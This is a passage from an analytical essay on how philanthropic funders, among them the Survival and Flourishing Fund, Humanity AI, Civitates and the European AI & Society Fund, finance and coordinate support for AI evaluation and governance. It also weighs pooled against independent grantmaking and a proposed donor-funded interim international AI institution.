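SFF's process has weaknesses. In 2021 the software assumed by default that the value of each additional dollar fell in a straight line, reaching zero at the largest sum the group could use. An applicant that persuaded recommenders it could spend $1 million therefore looked like a better place for $100,000 than one that needed exactly $100,000. Three of the twelve recommenders in 2025 were anonymous, so applicants could not judge their expertise or connections. SFF is also hard for other funders to plan around, because its grants exceeded the top of its own estimate in both 2024 and 2025.

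SFF's recommenders can publicly disown a grant that their colleagues support, and SFF marks the objection in its published list of grants. In 2024, for example, two people disowned a grant to the Charter Cities Institute. Other funders could easily copy this practice, which would warn donors about a disputed project without giving anyone a veto.

| Fund | Who pays | Size | Support for evaluation |
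|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI's pooled fund | Ten American foundations | $18m announced in 2026 | Eligible under the open call |
| European AI & Society Fund | 18 partners, mostly foundations | €3.5m budget for 2026 | Mostly indirect, through legal and advocacy work |
| AI Safety Fund | AI companies, foundations and individuals | Over $10m at launch | Its main purpose |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn, and Moskovitz from 2026 | $34.3m recommended in 2025 | Grants to METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI, among many others |

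### The institution that donors did not build

David Evan Harris and Anamitra Deb made the most ambitious proposal for joint action in *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI. Harris had worked on responsible AI at Meta, and Deb led Omidyar Network's work on responsible technology. They wanted one or more philanthropists to give tens of millions of dollars for an institution of 50 to 60 experts, which would run for three years or until the United Nations was ready to take it over.

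Harris and Deb thought governments were moving too slowly and writing incompatible rules, so they proposed an institution that would help any legislature that asked, design a licensing system for AI that countries could later adopt, look for harmful uses of AI, and write guidance on testing models before release. It would also keep a record of its failures for whoever replaced it. They called it "interim" because they accepted that a body created by donors would eventually need a democratic mandate.

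Harris and Deb's precedent was Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, who promised the UN $1 billion in 1997, when the United States was withholding more than that in dues. The money went through a new UN Foundation, and UN officials kept control over how it was used. But Turner was helping an organisation that already had member states, staff and a mandate, while Harris and Deb were asking donors to build the organisation first and hope that governments would want it.

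The budget was plausible at $250,000 a year for each expert, including travel and offices, which would have come to between $37.5 million and $45 million over three years. Harris and Deb wrote that philanthropy could have "easily funded" this, which seems optimistic for the time. By their own rough count, American private foundations gave over $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. That third comes to around $17 million a year, most of which the institution would have needed.

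No donor appears to have taken up Harris and Deb's idea. The UN acted alone in August 2025, when the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue on governing it. Neither does the practical work Harris and Deb had in mind, such as helping a legislature draft a law within weeks. Omidyar Network, Deb's employer, became a founding member of Humanity AI, whose open call is restricted to the United States.

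Money is a smaller obstacle now, since Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in one month this year. The handover is a harder problem because the proposal relied on the UN accepting an institution whose experts, priorities and working methods private donors had already chosen. No government had promised to pay for the fourth year either.

### What pooled funds cost in other fields

Civitates, a European fund for democracy and independent media, is a better guide to the running costs of a mature pool. According to NEF, it has 34 foundation partners, a budget of about €6 million for 2026 and the equivalent of six full-time staff, who support 78 organisations in 22 countries. If each employee costs €80,000 a year, staffing takes up about 8% of the budget. That is reasonable for choosing and supporting so many groups, but it leaves out the time the 34 foundations' own employees spend in meetings.

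Joint funds also have to keep their partners happy, which takes effort that a foundation making its own grants avoids. Civitates now asks each foundation for at least €100,000 a year. Smaller contributions still make up 18% of its budget, or about €1.1 million, although its rules say they should not exceed 5%. At least 11 partners must therefore be paying less than the minimum, and Civitates wants to persuade them to pay more without losing any of them.

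Two other pooled funds in the same update suggest that collaborative funds are slow to start but can move quickly later. The Alliance for Socially Engaged Arts, with 13 foundations, began its pilot in July 2024. Over the next eighteen months it hired a learning partner and commissioned research, and then invited its fellows to propose projects for grants of €30,000. The Alliance for Gender Equality in Europe, founded in 2021, approved three emergency grants of up to €30,000 between October 2025 and January 2026. It is now adding crisis grants of up to €15,000 that groups can apply for at any time.

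Grantees seem to like these funds, though the evidence comes from the funds themselves. The gender alliance found that 95% of those who received its organisational development grants reported greater capacity. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because it comes from grantees' final reports to a funder they might apply to again. The grants that groups choose to request are more convincing evidence. The European AI & Society Fund had record demand for its €5,000 grants for training and staff wellbeing, with requests from 29 groups. A large foundation might find grants that small too much trouble to make alone.

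This evidence is of limited use for AI evaluation because pools that make many small grants have not shown that they can sustain an expensive technical organisation for years. Civitates' whole annual budget would pay for only one or two six-person teams embedded at an AI company.

### The case for keeping funders apart

The best argument against close coordination is that a wrong decision by a pooled fund applies to everyone's money. Suppose five funders each have a 30% chance of recognising an unusual but valuable evaluator, while a pool of the same five, with more time and better information, has a 40% chance. The evaluator is much better off if the five decide independently, because the chance that at least one will say yes is 83%.

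Pooling works better than separate funding when a project is dangerous, because a single over-optimistic funder acting alone can pay for it. If each of the five funders independently has a 10% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one does is 41%. Careful joint review might bring it down to 5%. Funders should therefore coordinate most closely on work that could do serious damage, such as some biosecurity tests. Most grants to evaluators carry less risk, since a funder whose new benchmark turns out to be useless has only lost some money.

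Joint funding can also hurt rejected applicants. Some of the 310 proposals that the European AI & Society Fund turned down in its accountability round probably came from groups that would next have approached its partners. Those groups might not do much better at Civitates, which also supports work on holding technology companies to account. Twelve of the European fund's 18 partners, including the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations, also belong to Civitates, so the two funds are not fully independent, although they have separate staff and may well reach different decisions.

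SFF's 2026 round added themed rounds with specialist recommenders, partly to give another chance to groups that had not found support before, according to Granted AI, a directory of grants. The money still came through SFF, so this protects applicants more from a recommender's blind spots than from SFF's own.

Another concern is that large donors can gain too much power over the organisations they fund. In 2018 and 2019 the Gates Foundation gave the World Health Organization $531 million, about 9% of its budget. Only the United States gave more, at $893 million, or around 15%. Harris and Deb rightly cite the foundation's funding as proof that philanthropy can greatly increase what an international body can do. But an organisation that could lose 9% of its income if one donor withdrew also has a reason to care what that donor thinks.

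A pool can reduce this pressure on an evaluator, because no single partner can cut off its grant. It can also increase the pressure. An evaluator that receives 60% of its budget from a fund with 18 partners may appear to have 18 supporters, but a single decision by the fund could take away most of its budget. If AVERI were in this situation, it could easily satisfy on paper its rule that no donor should provide a majority of its money by counting each partner as a separate donor.

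Public-interest foundations currently coordinate too little more often than too much. Humanity AI's pool is a small part of its pledge, and the European partners keep most of their money outside the fund. AI safety funding is concentrated because Coefficient Giving provides more than half of it, which it would do even without coordinating with other funders. A pool that included Coefficient and smaller funders could spread power more widely, provided that Coefficient's vote was not proportional to its money.

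Funders could get many of the benefits of coordination without making decisions jointly. They could use one application form, publish their grants promptly, and tell each other in confidence why they rejected an applicant. Each funder could still back a project that all the others dislike. Joint commitments are worth the loss of control mainly when a project is too big for any one funder. For most funders other than Coefficient, permanent teams at five AI companies would be too big to fund alone, at $16 million to $28 million a year.

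Existing pooled funds could protect unpopular projects by borrowing an idea from SFF. A fund could reserve a tenth of its budget for projects that a single partner wants to support, and let the other partners object publicly but not block the grant. At Civitates, that would be about €600,000 a year, enough to fund roughly eight organisations at the current average amount.
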